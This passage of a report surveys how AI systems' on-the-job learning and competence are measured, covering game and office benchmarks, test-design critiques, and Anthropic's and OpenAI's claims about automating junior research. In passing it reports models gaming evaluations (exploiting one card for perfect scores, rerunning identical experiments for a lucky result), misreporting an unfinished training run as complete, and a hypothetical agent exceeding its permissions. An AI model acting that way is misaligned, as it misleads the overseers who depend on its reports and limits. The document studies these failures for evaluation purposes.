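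EBR-bench shows learning that lasts from one playthrough to the next, which EdgeBench doesn't test. But every playthrough covers the same first five days of a 20- to 25-day campaign, so a model can do well by writing down where the objectives are. Epoch could test whether the learning helps later in the campaign by starting two copies of a model there, one with the notes from the first five days and one without.

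### How people did at the same game

Between 15 July and 15 August 2026, Epoch had people play the game under similar conditions. It recruited 15 participants from its researchers' personal and professional networks, and 13 stayed. Some had played Earthborne Rangers before. They used a text-based website built on the same game engine, had the same ten playthroughs, and knew that only the last two would count. Epoch paid $30 an hour for up to 60 hours, with a bonus of 25% for reaching 10 objectives and 50% for reaching 15.

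Participants could stop early, but they had to say in advance which two playthroughs would be their last, so they couldn't wait for a good game and then stop.

The best participant achieved all 21 objectives. Epoch says that since the release of GPT-6 Astra, the leading models' average performance has been above the median participant's, and that they occasionally match the best participant. The 13 participants were volunteers from the researchers' own circles, so their median doesn't represent people in general.

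Scores at the end of practice are easier to compare than learning scores, because Epoch has to calculate the latter differently for people. It can start a fresh copy of a model for the two-playthrough run, but it can't make a person forget the game. For people, it subtracts the better of their first two playthroughs from the better of their last two. These invented results show why the difference matters:

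| | First two of ten | Separate run of two | Last two of ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person | 3 | – | 12 |
| Model | 6 | 8 | 11 |

The person's learning score is 12 − 3 = 9. The model's is 11 − 8 = 3 by Epoch's method, but would be 11 − 6 = 5 by the method Epoch uses for people. The model does worse at the start of the long run than in the short one because it uses those early games, which don't count, to explore. People may do the same, which would inflate their learning scores. But Epoch saw nobody sacrificing the first games in the records of people's play, and it thinks beginners would score low anyway.

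Epoch could publish the models' scores by both methods. It could also create a human version of the short run by recruiting a second group of people who play only twice and know that both games count. Because the comparison would be between groups, nobody would have to forget what they had learned. The comparison would need many more than 13 people, however, because people differ so much in how well they play such games to begin with.

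### An audit and a banned card

Epoch hired an outside firm, Generality Labs, to audit the first version of the test. As Epoch tells it, the auditors admired EBR-bench as a game benchmark but thought that it might hide some of the models' ability to learn. They made several suggestions:

| Auditors' suggestion | Epoch's reply |
|---|---|
| Run models without notes or compaction to see what these contribute | Partly adopted, through the two-playthrough runs |
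| Make models tidy their notes, which contained contradictions and irrelevant stories | Declined, because keeping good notes is part of the skill |
| Allow many more playthroughs | Declined after trying 18, which cost more and made little difference |
| Warn models before compaction, and time it to fall between games | Declined, because models have to cope with it in long tasks |
| Use one compaction method for every model | Declined, to test each model with the method its users would have |

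Epoch accepts that the test probably doesn't show the most that models can learn. Its replies make sense if the test is meant to show what a customer would get by switching on a model and leaving it to work. An office that intended to train its AI system properly would have someone check the notes every month, which is closer to the auditors' version. The last reply has a drawback in either case, since a model may improve at the game because its developer has improved the summaries.

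The next problem was that GPT-6 Astra got a perfect score in over half of its attempts by exploiting one very strong card, according to Benjamin Ou's Epoch AI staff page, which summarises his reports. The card let the model avoid most of the game's difficulties with fatigue and travel. Epoch banned it in September because it wanted to measure learning across the whole game, not whether a model could find a single trick.

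One argument against banning the card is that earlier models had used it without seeing how powerful it was, and working that out is arguably what a learner is supposed to do. An analyst who finds a spreadsheet function that does half of her report has become better at her job. But once one discovery is enough for a perfect score, the test can't measure anything else a model learns. Epoch plans to run new models with and without the card, which is a reasonable compromise.

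The ban affects the comparison with people. The participant with 21 objectives had also used the card, while the published scores for Astra and later models come from games without it. Epoch found that the ban made no significant difference to several other leading models, but it can compare the new scores only with human results from before the ban.

### New questions about the same database

*Continual Learning Bench* (Asawa, Glaze and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to how experience helps in an office. It has six settings, including a code base, a disease outbreak and a set of sales forecasts. In each one, the system works through a series of different problems that share something it can learn only by doing them. Two or three experts in the field reviewed each setting to check that it was realistic and that experience ought to help.

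In the database setting, the system answers 40 questions about an unfamiliar collection of product reviews. Table names are obscure, and prices are in cents for electronics but in dollars for everything else. The system is allowed up to 15 database look-ups per question and scores higher for using fewer. Halfway through, the database changes and some of what the system has learned becomes wrong. In the sales report example, this would be like the company replacing its branch codes in July while Model A's notes still list the old ones.

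Asawa and colleagues run each system twice on the same problems, once with its earlier experience and once starting afresh every time. They then divide the difference by the most that the system could have gained:

gain = (score with experience − score without) / (maximum score − score without)

Suppose a model avoids 40% of its look-ups without experience and 50% with it, and the most anyone could avoid is 80%. The model improved by 10 percentage points out of a possible 40, so its gain is 25%.

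Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the largest gain in the first results, 25.4%, using the simplest form of memory, which keeps the whole history in the context. With a notepad, the same model had a gain of 18.2%. ACE, a dedicated memory system that keeps a "playbook" of lessons, had a gain of 8.6% and was the most expensive system in the test, at $62.80 for a full run. Asawa and colleagues also found that systems often failed to correct early mistakes even after feedback showed that their answers were wrong.

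These gains are modest, but they are better evidence of learning on the job than a larger gain on a repeated task would be. The later questions are new, the limit on look-ups is the same with and without experience, and the comparison accounts for differences in difficulty between questions. But keeping the whole history works only while it fits in the context, and 40 questions about a database are a small fraction of a year's work.

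The results also come from models that developers have since replaced. Snorkel AI, a data company that helped build the benchmark, still lists Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.7 at the top of its leaderboard for the test. EBR-bench's learning scores changed so much between July and October that 25% may no longer be the best score available here.

### Business rules that agents have to discover

New employees also have to learn rules that aren't in any manual. Mishra, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Enterprise World Model Discovery in Dynamic Systems*, tested whether AI agents can do this in ServiceNow, software that companies use to manage requests and approvals. Changing one field can change another, create a record or start an approval, depending on rules that each company has written for itself. The researchers' version has 25 rules that the agent isn't told. The agent tries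 things out and builds a description of how the system behaves, which it revises when the rules change and uses again in the next version of the system.

The agent must then predict what 600 actions will do. The score is the overlap between the effects it predicts and those that occur. If it predicts four effects, four occur, and three match, there are five different effects in all, so the score is 3 out of 5, or 60%. The agent that kept its own description scored up to 9 points higher than one that looked up the rules again for each question.

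The agent can apply this learning to actions it hasn't tried, and the learning doesn't depend on a written policy as it does in the bank cases. But the 9-point difference is between two methods, so it doesn't measure the gain from practice. To measure that, the researchers would compare the same agent in a new version of the system with and without the description from the old version. The agent also only has to predict what an action will do, while an employee who knows that changing a delivery date will trigger an approval still has to decide whether to change it.

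## What a test of on-the-job competence must include

An employee who has learned an office's rules still has to notice when a request is unclear, decide which task to do first and know which decisions belong to someone else. Few of the AI tests described so far measure any of this. Psychologists who study work have had the same difficulty measuring these skills in people, because the records most employers keep, such as training grades and supervisors' ratings, also leave out much of the job.

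### What job performance consists of

The National Research Council's *Performance Assessment for the Workplace* (1991) describes a US Army project in which researchers, including the psychologist John Campbell, collected about 270 measurements from each soldier and combined them into five components of job performance. The right-hand column shows what each component means for the analyst who prepares the monthly sales report.

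| Component | Main evidence | Equivalent for the analyst |
|---|---|---|
| Core technical proficiency | Practical and written tests | Preparing the report |
| General soldiering proficiency | Practical and written tests | Finding files, writing clear emails |
| Effort and leadership | Ratings and some official records | Finishing difficult work unprompted, helping colleagues |
| Personal discipline | Ratings and some official records | Following rules, staying within her authority |
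| Physical fitness and military bearing | Ratings and some official records | None |

Tests of knowledge and reasoning were the best predictors of both kinds of proficiency. For the other three components, measures of personality and interests improved the predictions and were sometimes the best predictors. So even among people, a high exam score predicts effort and discipline poorly. There is even less reason to assume that a model that writes excellent reports will also respect the limits of its job.

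The National Research Council's committee calls a measure of performance *deficient* if it leaves out an important part of the job and *contaminated* if it depends on something that isn't part of the job. A test without deadlines is deficient for a job full of them. A test that gives no marks for an answer in the wrong file format is contaminated if nobody in the office would mind.

### The military's hands-on tests

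In 1980, the Department of Defense told Congress that a scoring error on the military entrance test had let in about 250,000 recruits who wouldn't normally have met the minimum standard. Congress wanted to know how well these recruits were doing their jobs. Nobody knew, because the armed services had mostly compared test scores with grades in training. The department responded with the Job Performance Measurement project, which tested more than 15,000 service members in about 30 entry-level jobs.

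For each job, the researchers started from a list of all the tasks and removed the redundant or outdated ones. That left 300 to 400, from which they chose about 15 for a hands-on test. They broke each task into steps, and an examiner watched and marked each step as right or wrong. The examiners needed training to keep quiet, because those who had been supervisors tended to correct people's mistakes and show them how to do the task.

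Two of the services analysed the errors in their scores and found that the choice of tasks mattered a lot, while the choice of examiner made almost no difference. According to the National Research Council, even six to eight hours of testing per person covered too few tasks. Anyone testing AI against a clear checklist should therefore pay for more tasks before more markers. This applies less to work such as a sales commentary, which is harder to divide into steps that are plainly right or wrong.

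Hands-on tests are expensive, so the researchers also tried cheaper measures on the same people. The table gives each cheaper measure's correlation with the hands-on scores, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 means a perfect one.

| Cheaper measure | Jobs | Correlation with hands-on score |
|---|---|---|
| Explaining to an interviewer how to do a task | Three in the Air Force | 0.54 to 0.81 |
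| Written test of job knowledge | Army, Navy and Marine Corps | 0.35 to 0.61 |
| Written test of what the training school taught | Nine in the Army | 0.14 to 0.58 |
| Ratings of performance in the job | Nine in the Army | 0.18 to 0.28 |

The correlations would be somewhat higher if every measure were perfectly reliable. For one Navy job, adjusting for unreliability raises the correlation with the written test from 0.43 to 0.55. But the ratings would still be the weakest substitute in the Army jobs. The ratings may partly reflect effort and discipline, which the hands-on tests left out, so they weren't necessarily wrong. Still, their low correlations suggest that a manager's general impression of an AI system is a poor substitute for checking its work.

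The 7,093 people in the comparison worked in 23 jobs and were grouped by length of service and by their results on a test of general ability. At every level of ability, hands-on scores were higher in each longer-serving group. However, the most able people in their first year scored slightly higher on average than the least able after more than three years. A model that matched the most able beginners would also match the least able veterans, so the amount of experience its score is equivalent to depends on which people the tester recruits.

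These averages come from different people at each stage, so people leaving may have affected them. The project also concentrated on people with at least six months in the job, which leaves out most of the period when the windshield installers improved fastest.

The project measured what people *can* do, not what they *will* do in an ordinary week. That suited its purpose, since the entrance test wasn't designed to measure motivation. AI benchmarks are also mostly can-do tests. A model that can reconcile two sets of figures when instructed to may not do so unprompted in its ninth week on the job. Watching it work for nine weeks might not show whether it would, because some critical tasks come up so rarely that an observer could easily miss them, as the National Research Council points out about people. A tester therefore has to plant such tasks in the model's work.

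### Nine requirements and how to measure them

The demands of junior work, together with the Army's components of effort and discipline, give nine requirements for an AI system in a junior role:

| Requirement | Observable measure |
|---|---|
| Finding missing information | Share of tasks in which the worker finds a necessary fact that is in the files but not in the brief |
| Asking when a request is unclear | Share of unclear requests that lead to a question before work starts, and number of questions about clear ones |
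| Ordering competing tasks | Share of deadlines met when tasks clash, with urgent ones counting for more |
| Using feedback | Share of the manager's comments that the next draft deals with, and number of new errors |
| Carrying lessons forward | How often a corrected mistake recurs in a later, different task |
| Noticing its own errors | Share of errors that the worker reports before anyone else finds them |
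| Consistency over weeks | Success rate on familiar kinds of task in each week, including the worst one |
| Staying within granted authority | Number of logged actions that its written permissions don't allow |
| Supervisor time | Minutes spent explaining, answering, checking and correcting |

Some of these measures can mislead on their own. Suppose a manager sends 20 requests, 5 of them unclear. A worker who asks about all 20 catches every unclear request but interrupts the manager 15 times unnecessarily. A worker who asks about four unclear requests and one clear one is probably more useful.

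Errors that nobody finds can also make a worker seem better at noticing errors than they are. If a worker reports three errors and the manager finds three more, the worker seems to have noticed half. If a later audit finds another six, the share falls to a quarter. A tester therefore needs an independent check of at least a sample of the work.

A test needs to measure separately whether an agent stays within its authority, because a high success rate can hide a serious breach. An agent that deletes another department's files while preparing 50 correct reports would still score 100% on the reports.

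Existing tests cover some of the requirements in the table. APEX-Agents hides the relevant files among irrelevant ones, EdgeBench lets agents use feedback, and EBR-bench tests whether agents retain lessons from one game to the next. Fewer tests combine several requirements in one simulated workplace.

### A simulated intern

In *The Agent's First Day*, Fu, Mei and colleagues (2026) put AI agents in the role of a company intern. Their benchmark, TraineeBench, has 181 task templates, such as auditing transactions or planning an advertising campaign. Software fills in the names, files and figures at random, so an agent can't succeed by memorising an earlier version. The main test has 50 scenarios, each with two to six tasks with deadlines.

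The instructions leave out something the agent needs, such as a manual, a password or a colleague's unwritten preference, so it has to search the files or question simulated colleagues. Some tasks interrupt others. For example, an agent may have to stop work to attend a meeting, where it may receive a new assignment.

A program checks several points in each task. Suppose a scenario has three tasks, and the agent passes 4 of 4 checks on one, 2 of 4 on another and 0 of 5 on the last. Its checkpoint score is the average of 100%, 50% and 0%, which is 50%, but it has completed only one of the three tasks.

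| Model | Tasks completed | Checkpoint score | Tool uses per scenario |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5 | 45% | 72% | 79 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 35% | 63% | 232 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 23% | 59% | 75 |
| GPT-5.1 | 23% | 49% | 62 |
| GPT-4o | 13% | 38% | 51 |

Fu and colleagues credit Gemini 3 Flash's result partly to its thoroughness, since it took far more steps than the mid-ranked models. But GLM-5 completed more tasks with about a third as many tool uses, so the quality of searches seems to matter more than their number. All of these models now have stronger successors, so the scores are weak evidence of how the best current systems would perform.

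The breakdown by type of task will probably date less quickly. GPT-4o scored 70% on time management but only 34% on tasks in which it had to look for clues, a difference that a single average would hide. It could keep appointments but often failed to find information it hadn't been given.

Some models also completed a smaller share of their tasks when they had more of them. Gemini 3 Flash completed 50% when it had two tasks and 36% when it had six. (Its overall figure of 35% is lower than its result at every workload, so the two sets of figures must come from different runs or contain an error.) Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-5.1 showed no clear decline.

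To test learning, Fu and colleagues gave agents the same kinds of task on two simulated days, with different details. After the first day, the agents learned which checks they had missed and wrote down lessons for the second. The test included only two models. GPT-4o's checkpoint score fell from 42% to 36%, and DeepSeek-R1's fell from 36% to 33%. Both improved slightly on hard tasks and got worse on easy ones. According to the researchers, an agent often failed a different check on the second day, so its lessons didn't help and may have misled it.

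The drop could also have occurred because the second day's details happened to be harder. Running the second day without the lessons would settle this. Until someone does that with newer models, this part of TraineeBench is a useful design with inconclusive results.

Hints from people helped far more, raising GPT-4o's average score on a selection of hard tasks from 24% to 83%. The model could evidently do much of the work once it had guidance on how to approach it. An employer would have to count the time people spend giving such hints, but TraineeBench doesn't measure colleagues' time.

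TheAgentCompany, a benchmark from 2024, already had agents work across several applications and gave credit for intermediate steps. In Fu and colleagues' comparison, it lacks TraineeBench's hidden information and randomly changing details.

### What the next person needs

A simulated office is of limited use if its checks ignore half of the work. In *Designing Benchmarks for Knowledge Work* (2026), Hua, Na and colleagues propose that anyone who publishes such a benchmark should state four things:

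- the activity it represents, such as analysis or record-keeping
- the setting, including the materials, tools and role, and the point in the workflow where the task starts
- the work product, meaning everything that the next person or system needs
- the part of that product that the score actually checks

They then compare the last two. If the instructions or the benchmark's own claims require something that the score doesn't check, they call the omission an *evaluation gap*, and the tester should add a check or claim less. If only the wider workplace requires it, they call it a *scope boundary*. For instance, one GDPval task asks for a tool to assess the risks of grant applicants. A real office would also need someone to sign off on the tool and file it, but GDPval doesn't claim to test that.

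Hua and colleagues looked for evaluation gaps in 25 public tasks from APEX-SWE, a software benchmark from Mercor. They read the test code and judged that, in 13 of the tasks, work with wrong data could pass every test. One task requires a program that uploads a list of users. The researchers wrote one version that uploaded five made-up users, another that uploaded only the first row, and a third that scrambled the email addresses. All three passed all six tests, but one extra check that compared the uploaded rows with the original list caught them.

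In another task, a program passed all 14 tests by uploading an empty table, without ever opening the ticketing system. The gaps in the tests were mostly in tasks that produce many records, as a junior analyst's work often does. If the wholesale company checked only the grand total of its sales report, a workbook that swapped two branches' sales would pass.

### A twelve-week trial

A trial in a real office could cover all nine requirements. In this example, which uses invented numbers, the wholesale company from earlier hires four new analysts and starts four copies of one AI system on the same Monday. The copies have the same weights but keep separate notes, so the company can see how much their results vary. All eight workers have the same manager, files, software and written permissions, and they ask all their questions in writing.

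Each worker gets eight tasks a week, which is about 40 hours' work for a new analyst. Six are regular work, such as the stock summary, and the manager comments on each. The other two require the worker to apply the office's rules to files and questions they haven't seen before, and the manager doesn't comment on these.

Each analyst gets the 24 unseen tasks in a different order, and each AI copy follows one analyst's order. Otherwise, a run of easy tasks in the last weeks could look like learning. A fifth copy of the AI, which never keeps notes, also does all 24. If the four experienced copies match it in the first week and beat it by the eleventh, the difference is a practice gain.

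The company also plants four problems for each worker every week. These are a request with a missing fact, an unclear request, a clash of deadlines and an opportunity to exceed the worker's permissions, such as a branch manager's request to change a figure that only the accounts department may change. Even if the four AI copies stay within their permissions all 48 times, the true rate of breaches could be as high as 6%, at 95% confidence.

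On Monday morning of week 12, the office receives a memo changing how it counts returned goods. Until then, it has counted them in the month of the original sale. Now it must count them in the month they come back. The company records how many of that week's reports follow the new rule. It also gives the memo to the copy without notes. If that copy makes fewer mistakes than the experienced ones, their old notes are causing errors. One week is enough to show whether workers switch to the new rule, but not how long old habits last.

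The main score is:

accepted tasks ÷ hours of supervision

A task counts as accepted if the manager can send out the work after at most 30 minutes of correction. Supervision time includes explaining, answering questions, reading and correcting, even when the work is rejected. A manager could raise the score by barely reading anything, so a second reviewer, who sees only the finished files, checks one accepted task in five. The worker gets no credit for a task with a serious error.

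The manager will also check eight versions of some assignments, and the eighth is quicker to check than the first, so the company varies whether the manager reads the people's work or the AI's first.

### When the faster worker scores lower

These are invented results for one AI copy and one new analyst in week 6:

| | AI system | New analyst |
|---|---|---|
| Time to finish eight tasks | 3 hours | 38 hours |
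| Tasks accepted | 7 | 6 |
| Manager's time explaining and answering | 10 min | 60 min |
| Manager's time reading and checking | 270 min | 120 min |
| Manager's time correcting | 80 min | 60 min |
| Total supervision | 6 hours | 4 hours |
| Accepted tasks per hour of supervision | 1.2 | 1.5 |

The AI is more than ten times as fast as the analyst and has more work accepted, but it scores lower. It asks almost no questions and doesn't say where its figures come from, so the manager spends 34 minutes checking each of its tasks, compared with 15 for each of the analyst's. If the AI listed its sources and checking took 24 minutes, the two scores would be about equal.

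With 24 hours a week for supervision, the manager could get 28 accepted tasks from four copies of the AI, or 36 from six analysts. But if the manager earns $60 an hour, each analyst earns $30 an hour and each copy of the AI costs $40 a week to run, an accepted task costs about $57 from the AI and $230 from an analyst. Accepted tasks per hour of supervision is the right score for a company short of managers, and cost per accepted task suits one short of money.

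The score also becomes meaningless when supervision is close to zero. A worker who completes one easy task that takes two minutes to check scores 30. The company should publish the number of accepted tasks next to the score. It should show both for every week, because a new analyst should need less supervision over time.

### Realism, cost and privacy

This trial takes 1,920 hours of the analysts' time and, at the week-6 rates, 480 hours of the manager's. That is about as much human time as METR's original study took, but it covers only one AI system in one office. With four people in a group, the trial could detect only large differences. The analysts should come from the company's normal recruitment, since the military results show how much a comparison can depend on who the beginners are.

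The trial is hard to repeat. By the end, the analysts are no longer new, the manager knows the answers, and the AI's developer may have released a successor. The company could save the task stream and replay it for later models, with a prepared sheet in place of the manager's replies. But the replay would leave out anything that depends on what the worker does, such as the manager trying a different explanation after the first one fails.

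Real files also contain information about customers and staff, and the trial records every mistake that four new employees make. The company would need those employees' consent and would have to promise not to use the records in decisions about their jobs. It could replace names and prices in the files, but this might remove clues that people rely on, such as the name of a customer who always pays late. Publishing the tasks would let others check the results, but developers might then train models on those tasks.

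A simulated office like TraineeBench avoids most of these problems. Its files are invented, and it can produce fresh versions of the same tasks for every new model. A program can check whether an agent found a hidden fact, questioned a simulated colleague about an unclear request, met its deadlines and stayed within its permissions. It can also test whether the agent applies earlier lessons to later tasks and follows a changed procedure, provided that each test includes a run without notes. Consistency is in some ways easier to test, because the tester can run the same simulated month a hundred times.

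A test can only partly meet two other requirements. A program that has the correct figures can count how many of an agent's errors the agent itself reports, but only for the kinds of error the tester anticipated. The program can also generate feedback, but real managers' comments are often vague or contradict their earlier ones.

A program can count an agent's questions and measure the length of its reports, but testers need real supervisors to find out how many minutes a manager spends on them. According to the National Research Council, the military project's designers treated the hands-on test as the standard for judging cheaper measures. AI testers could use a workplace trial to judge the simulation in the same way, by putting several AI systems through both and checking whether the two rank them in the same order. Three systems are too few, because two unrelated tests would produce the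 same order by chance one time in 6. With five systems, that falls to one time in 120.

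## Checking test results in real workplaces

Few companies will run a twelve-week trial every time a developer releases a model. Most will look at the benchmark scores and guess what they mean for their own work. A company can check its guesses by writing them down and comparing them with what happens.

### A prediction and a log

In the test with ten sales reports, 40% of Model A's reports and 70% of Model B's needed no more than 30 minutes of correction. Suppose the wholesale company expects similar results on its everyday assignments. Without a prediction made in advance, almost any result could look like a success afterwards. So before switching to Model B, the manager writes down that about 70% should pass and that anything under 55% will count as a failed prediction.

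The company then logs every assignment that comes in, whether or not anyone gives it to the AI. These figures are invented:

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Pass rate on the test | 40% | 70% |
| Assignments that came in | 100 | 100 |
| Given to the AI | 30 | 60 |
| Passed | 18 | 42 |
| Pass rate on assignments given to the AI | 60% | 70% |
| Share of all assignments | 18% | 42% |

The pass rate at work rose by only 10 points because the manager trusted Model B with harder assignments. The test may still have been accurate. To check it fairly, the manager would have to choose the AI's assignments by coin toss for a few weeks, so that both models got an ordinary mix of easy and hard ones.

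The log also needs to include people's time. Suppose an assignment takes an analyst 3 hours without a model. Reading and correcting an acceptable draft takes 55 minutes, and a bad draft wastes 40 minutes before the analyst starts again. Over 100 assignments, Model A saves about 30 of the 300 hours (10%) and Model B saves about 75 (25%).

To show that the test is useful, the company has to keep the log through several model releases and check whether the largest jumps in test scores bring the largest savings. After a single switch between models, scores and savings could both rise for unrelated reasons.

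### Three tasks at Epoch AI

The staff member at Epoch AI who tried to automate his own work in February 2026 followed part of this procedure. He spent 30 to 60 minutes on each of three tasks, and counted a task as done only if he would use the result. He also published forecasts, which anyone can check later:

| Task | Result in February 2026 | Chance of success by the end of 2026 | Even chance by |
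|---|---|---|---|
| Rebuild the web interface of an economic model | Working site with wrong predictions and missing features | 10% | Late 2027 |
| Write an article from supplied data | Readable, but with too many errors to use | 5% | Late 2028 or early 2029 |
| Copy a finished article from Google Docs to Substack and Epoch's website | Main text copied to Substack, footnotes made up | 10% | Mid-2028 |

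METR's time horizons would have predicted two of these failures. Epoch AI guessed that the web interface would take a person several days, while the best models had horizons of five or six hours. Publishing an article takes the staff member about two hours, but horizons are much shorter for visual computer use, which reduces METR's five hours to between 3 and 7.5 minutes. GDPval was more misleading about writing the newsletter article. The best model already matched or beat professionals in 74% of GDPval's comparisons, but Claude Opus 4.5 couldn't write one usable article even with about forty comments to help it.

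Three tasks and one judge are too few to show which benchmark is better. The judge also knew that an AI had done the work, and he compared the AI's article with his own. A colleague could mark both versions without knowing who wrote them.

Repeating the test would take few resources and be informative. The forecast for the web interface assumed that time horizons would double about twice in 2026, from roughly 6 hours to 24. METR's estimate for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview had reached 17.4 hours by spring. If time horizons are a good guide to this kind of work, a model should be able to rebuild the interface before late 2027.

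### Anthropic's entry-level researcher

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy ties the company's precautions to what its models can do. A version from March 2025 added a separate threshold for automating entry-level AI research, according to the policy's update page (Anthropic, 2026). According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6, a model would cross this threshold if it could do the whole job of a new researcher who works remotely for Anthropic. If a model had crossed it, the company would have had to explain how it had brought the risk of the model pursuing misaligned goals down to an acceptable level.

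Anthropic at first used automated tests to rule out that a model could fill the role of a junior researcher. By November 2025, Claude Opus 4.5 had roughly reached the scores above which the tests could no longer rule this out. Anthropic noted that the tests covered short tasks a junior researcher might do on any given day, not the longer work the role requires, so it gave more weight to its staff's opinions.

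| Model | Staff asked | Question | First answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 18, mostly heavy users of Claude Code | Can it completely automate a junior machine-learning researcher? | None thought it met the threshold; 2 called it a near-complete replacement, with caveats |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 16, from a wider range of roles | Could better scaffolding and tools make it a replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months? | 11 unlikely, 3 likely, 2 already possible |
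| Claude Mythos Preview | 18 | Much the same | 1 already a replacement, 4 a 50% chance within three months |

Anthropic reported that none of the 16 believed Opus 4.6 could become such a replacement within three months, after it had followed up with the five people who gave the higher answers. The company said these five had either been thinking of a different or easier threshold, or had become more pessimistic on reflection. Anthropic didn't follow up on the answers about Mythos Preview, but suspects that those numbers would have fallen too.

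METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) found several faults in the Opus 4.6 survey. One of the five never directly said that the model fell short. The lowest available answer, "unlikely", covered any chance below 50%, so someone who thought the chance was 45% had to give the same answer as someone who thought it was 1%. People were also told in the survey that it would help decide whether the model had crossed a safety threshold, and that the relevant capabilities were ones "we don't expect to see". Contacting only the people who gave high answers could bias the result in one direction.

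METR also doubts that employees can judge accurately how AI affects their work, based on its own randomised trials with programmers. It still agreed with Anthropic that the risk of Opus 4.6 causing a catastrophe by automating research was very low. But it relied on other evidence for this, including its own tests and months of public use without credible reports of such automation. (Anthropic could have vetoed the review's publication, though it made no redactions.)

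The surveys are also too small to track progress. Five of the 16 respondents initially gave one of the higher answers for Opus 4.6, a share with a 95% interval of 14% to 56%. Five of 18 did so for Mythos Preview, if the one and the four in the table are different people. The two shares are nearly the same, even though Mythos Preview does much better on METR's tasks.

None of the 16 staff surveyed thought the step from Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6 was bigger than the previous step, from Sonnet 4.5 to Opus 4.5. But METR's main estimate rose from 4.9 hours for Opus 4.5 to 12 for Opus 4.6, in about three months. METR's lower estimate for Opus 4.6, based on its private tasks alone, is a little over 7 hours, which fits the staff's impression better.

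### High scores and daily mistakes

Mythos Preview looks much better than an entry-level researcher on some of Anthropic's automated tests. In one, it made a program run 399 times as fast. Anthropic estimates that a 300-fold speedup would take an expert about 40 hours.

Staff still reported that, in everyday use, the model was weak at managing vague, week-long tasks, understanding the organisation's priorities and checking its own work. In one session, a user found four factual errors in a tutorial it had written, and the model found four more when asked to "triple-check". It then reported that a training run was complete, having mistaken the target for the progress so far. In another session, it ran about 160 extra experiments, mostly repeating identical code to get a lucky measurement.

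Anthropic chose these cases to illustrate common problems, so they don't show how often the problems occur. Still, a model that saves 40 hours on one program can take up someone's afternoon with a bad tutorial.

### What replaced the threshold

On 10 February 2026, Anthropic wrote that it was becoming harder to rule out the entry-level threshold, and that doing so required more subjective judgements than it would like. Two weeks later, it published a complete rewrite of the policy. In the wording from April, a model crosses the new threshold if it can do either of two things:

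- replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and research engineers at a competitive cost
- dramatically speed up AI progress, for example by doubling its pace, through the automation of AI research

A model could now do everything a first-year researcher does without crossing the threshold. If a model crosses it, Anthropic will pursue the relevant goals on its public list of planned safety work, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis of the new policy.

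The second condition covers a case the old threshold missed. METR points out that AI could write all the code, run all the experiments and analyse the results while people still chose the research direction. Research could then go much faster even though nobody had lost their job to a model.

The new threshold also depends on judgement. Anthropic tracks how fast its models' combined benchmark scores are rising, reasoning that they would rise faster if AI were speeding up progress. It found gains above the earlier trend for Mythos Preview, but attributed them to causes other than AI. The main reason it gave for saying the model hadn't crossed the threshold was its staff's experience of using the model every day.

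### OpenAI's research intern

OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (September 2026) that it had built an "automated research intern". It had set this goal the previous autumn, with a September deadline. OpenAI defines such an intern as one that can handle clearly specified tasks under human direction, including tasks that would take a skilled researcher several days.

OpenAI had an AI agent review its researchers' sessions with coding agents and judge whether each task had succeeded and how long it would have taken a person. OpenAI excluded tasks whose outcome was uncertain. From January to July, success rates generally rose across several ranges of task length. But over the last six months, more than half of the successful 4–8 hour tasks involved at least one human intervention.

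Needing help doesn't disqualify the system as an intern, since human interns need it too. But a ten-second hint and an hour of repairs both count as an intervention. If ten tasks would each have taken a researcher 6 hours, and six of them need a 5-minute correction, people spend half an hour to save 60 hours of work. If the same six need two hours each, people spend 12 hours. To tell these cases apart, readers would need OpenAI to publish how long people spent helping and how long they spent on failed tasks.

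The researchers also chose which tasks to delegate, as the manager did at the wholesale company, so a rising success rate could mean that the agents got better or that the researchers learned what to ask for. Both help OpenAI, but only better agents would immediately help a new user.

OpenAI's other figures mostly measure use. By mid-August, the median researcher was using more than $600 of computing a day at OpenAI's public prices, and agents were running for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every workday of human labour. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* cautions that this ratio shows how much work OpenAI hands to agents, not how many researchers they could replace. Eight hours of an agent's work on a faulty program add the same amount to the ratio whether or not the agent fixes it.

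Researchers at OpenAI now ask colleagues fewer questions, which is a better sign of real help. Posts in one of the company's main technical support channels have declined, and it knows of no shift to another channel run by people. Several teams that held office hours noticed falling attendance, and one stopped holding them. This measure records a change in what people do, and nobody was trying to score well on it. It doesn't show whether the agents' answers were as good as the colleagues' would have been.

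### Why the two claims can both be true

OpenAI says it has an automated intern, while Anthropic said in the spring that its best model couldn't replace an entry-level researcher. Both can be true, because OpenAI's intern has to finish tasks that someone else has defined, with help if necessary, whereas a model replacing an Anthropic researcher would have had to do the whole job.

Both companies also judged their own systems, and they had different incentives. Anthropic would have taken on extra obligations if its system had crossed the threshold, while OpenAI could announce an on-time success if its system met the goal. Both companies may still have judged correctly. An outside group with access to the logs could resolve much of the doubt by grading a random sample of delegated tasks, including failures, against a standard set in advance.

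The two claims also differ in how much supervision they allow. People can use either "intern" or "entry-level" for a worker who needs an hour of help a day or one who needs an hour a month, so neither term is a clear measure of skill. Such a claim is testable only if the person making it specifies which tasks the AI does, how much help it gets and who accepts the result.

### Research questions and software releases

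In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) tested agents on work that the agents' developers hadn't chosen. They gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions behind two papers that hadn't yet been published, so the agents couldn't have memorised the answers. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' authors rejected both results. Another run with GPT-5.6 Sol on one of the papers ended similarly.

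Two papers are too few to estimate a success rate. The authors may also have been strict judges, because they had already decided how to answer these questions themselves. Adding a few attempts by junior researchers, without telling the authors which were which, would show how strict they were. In METR's study of software patches, maintainers rejected about a third of the human work. Even so, the agents' failures resemble those Anthropic's staff described, in which a model can do the technical work but has poor judgement about what would answer the question.

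Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI tools raised programmers' coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, and that downloads didn't rise to match, according to MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity* (2026). If the two percentages describe the same programmers, each release took up to 2.2 times as much coding activity as before.

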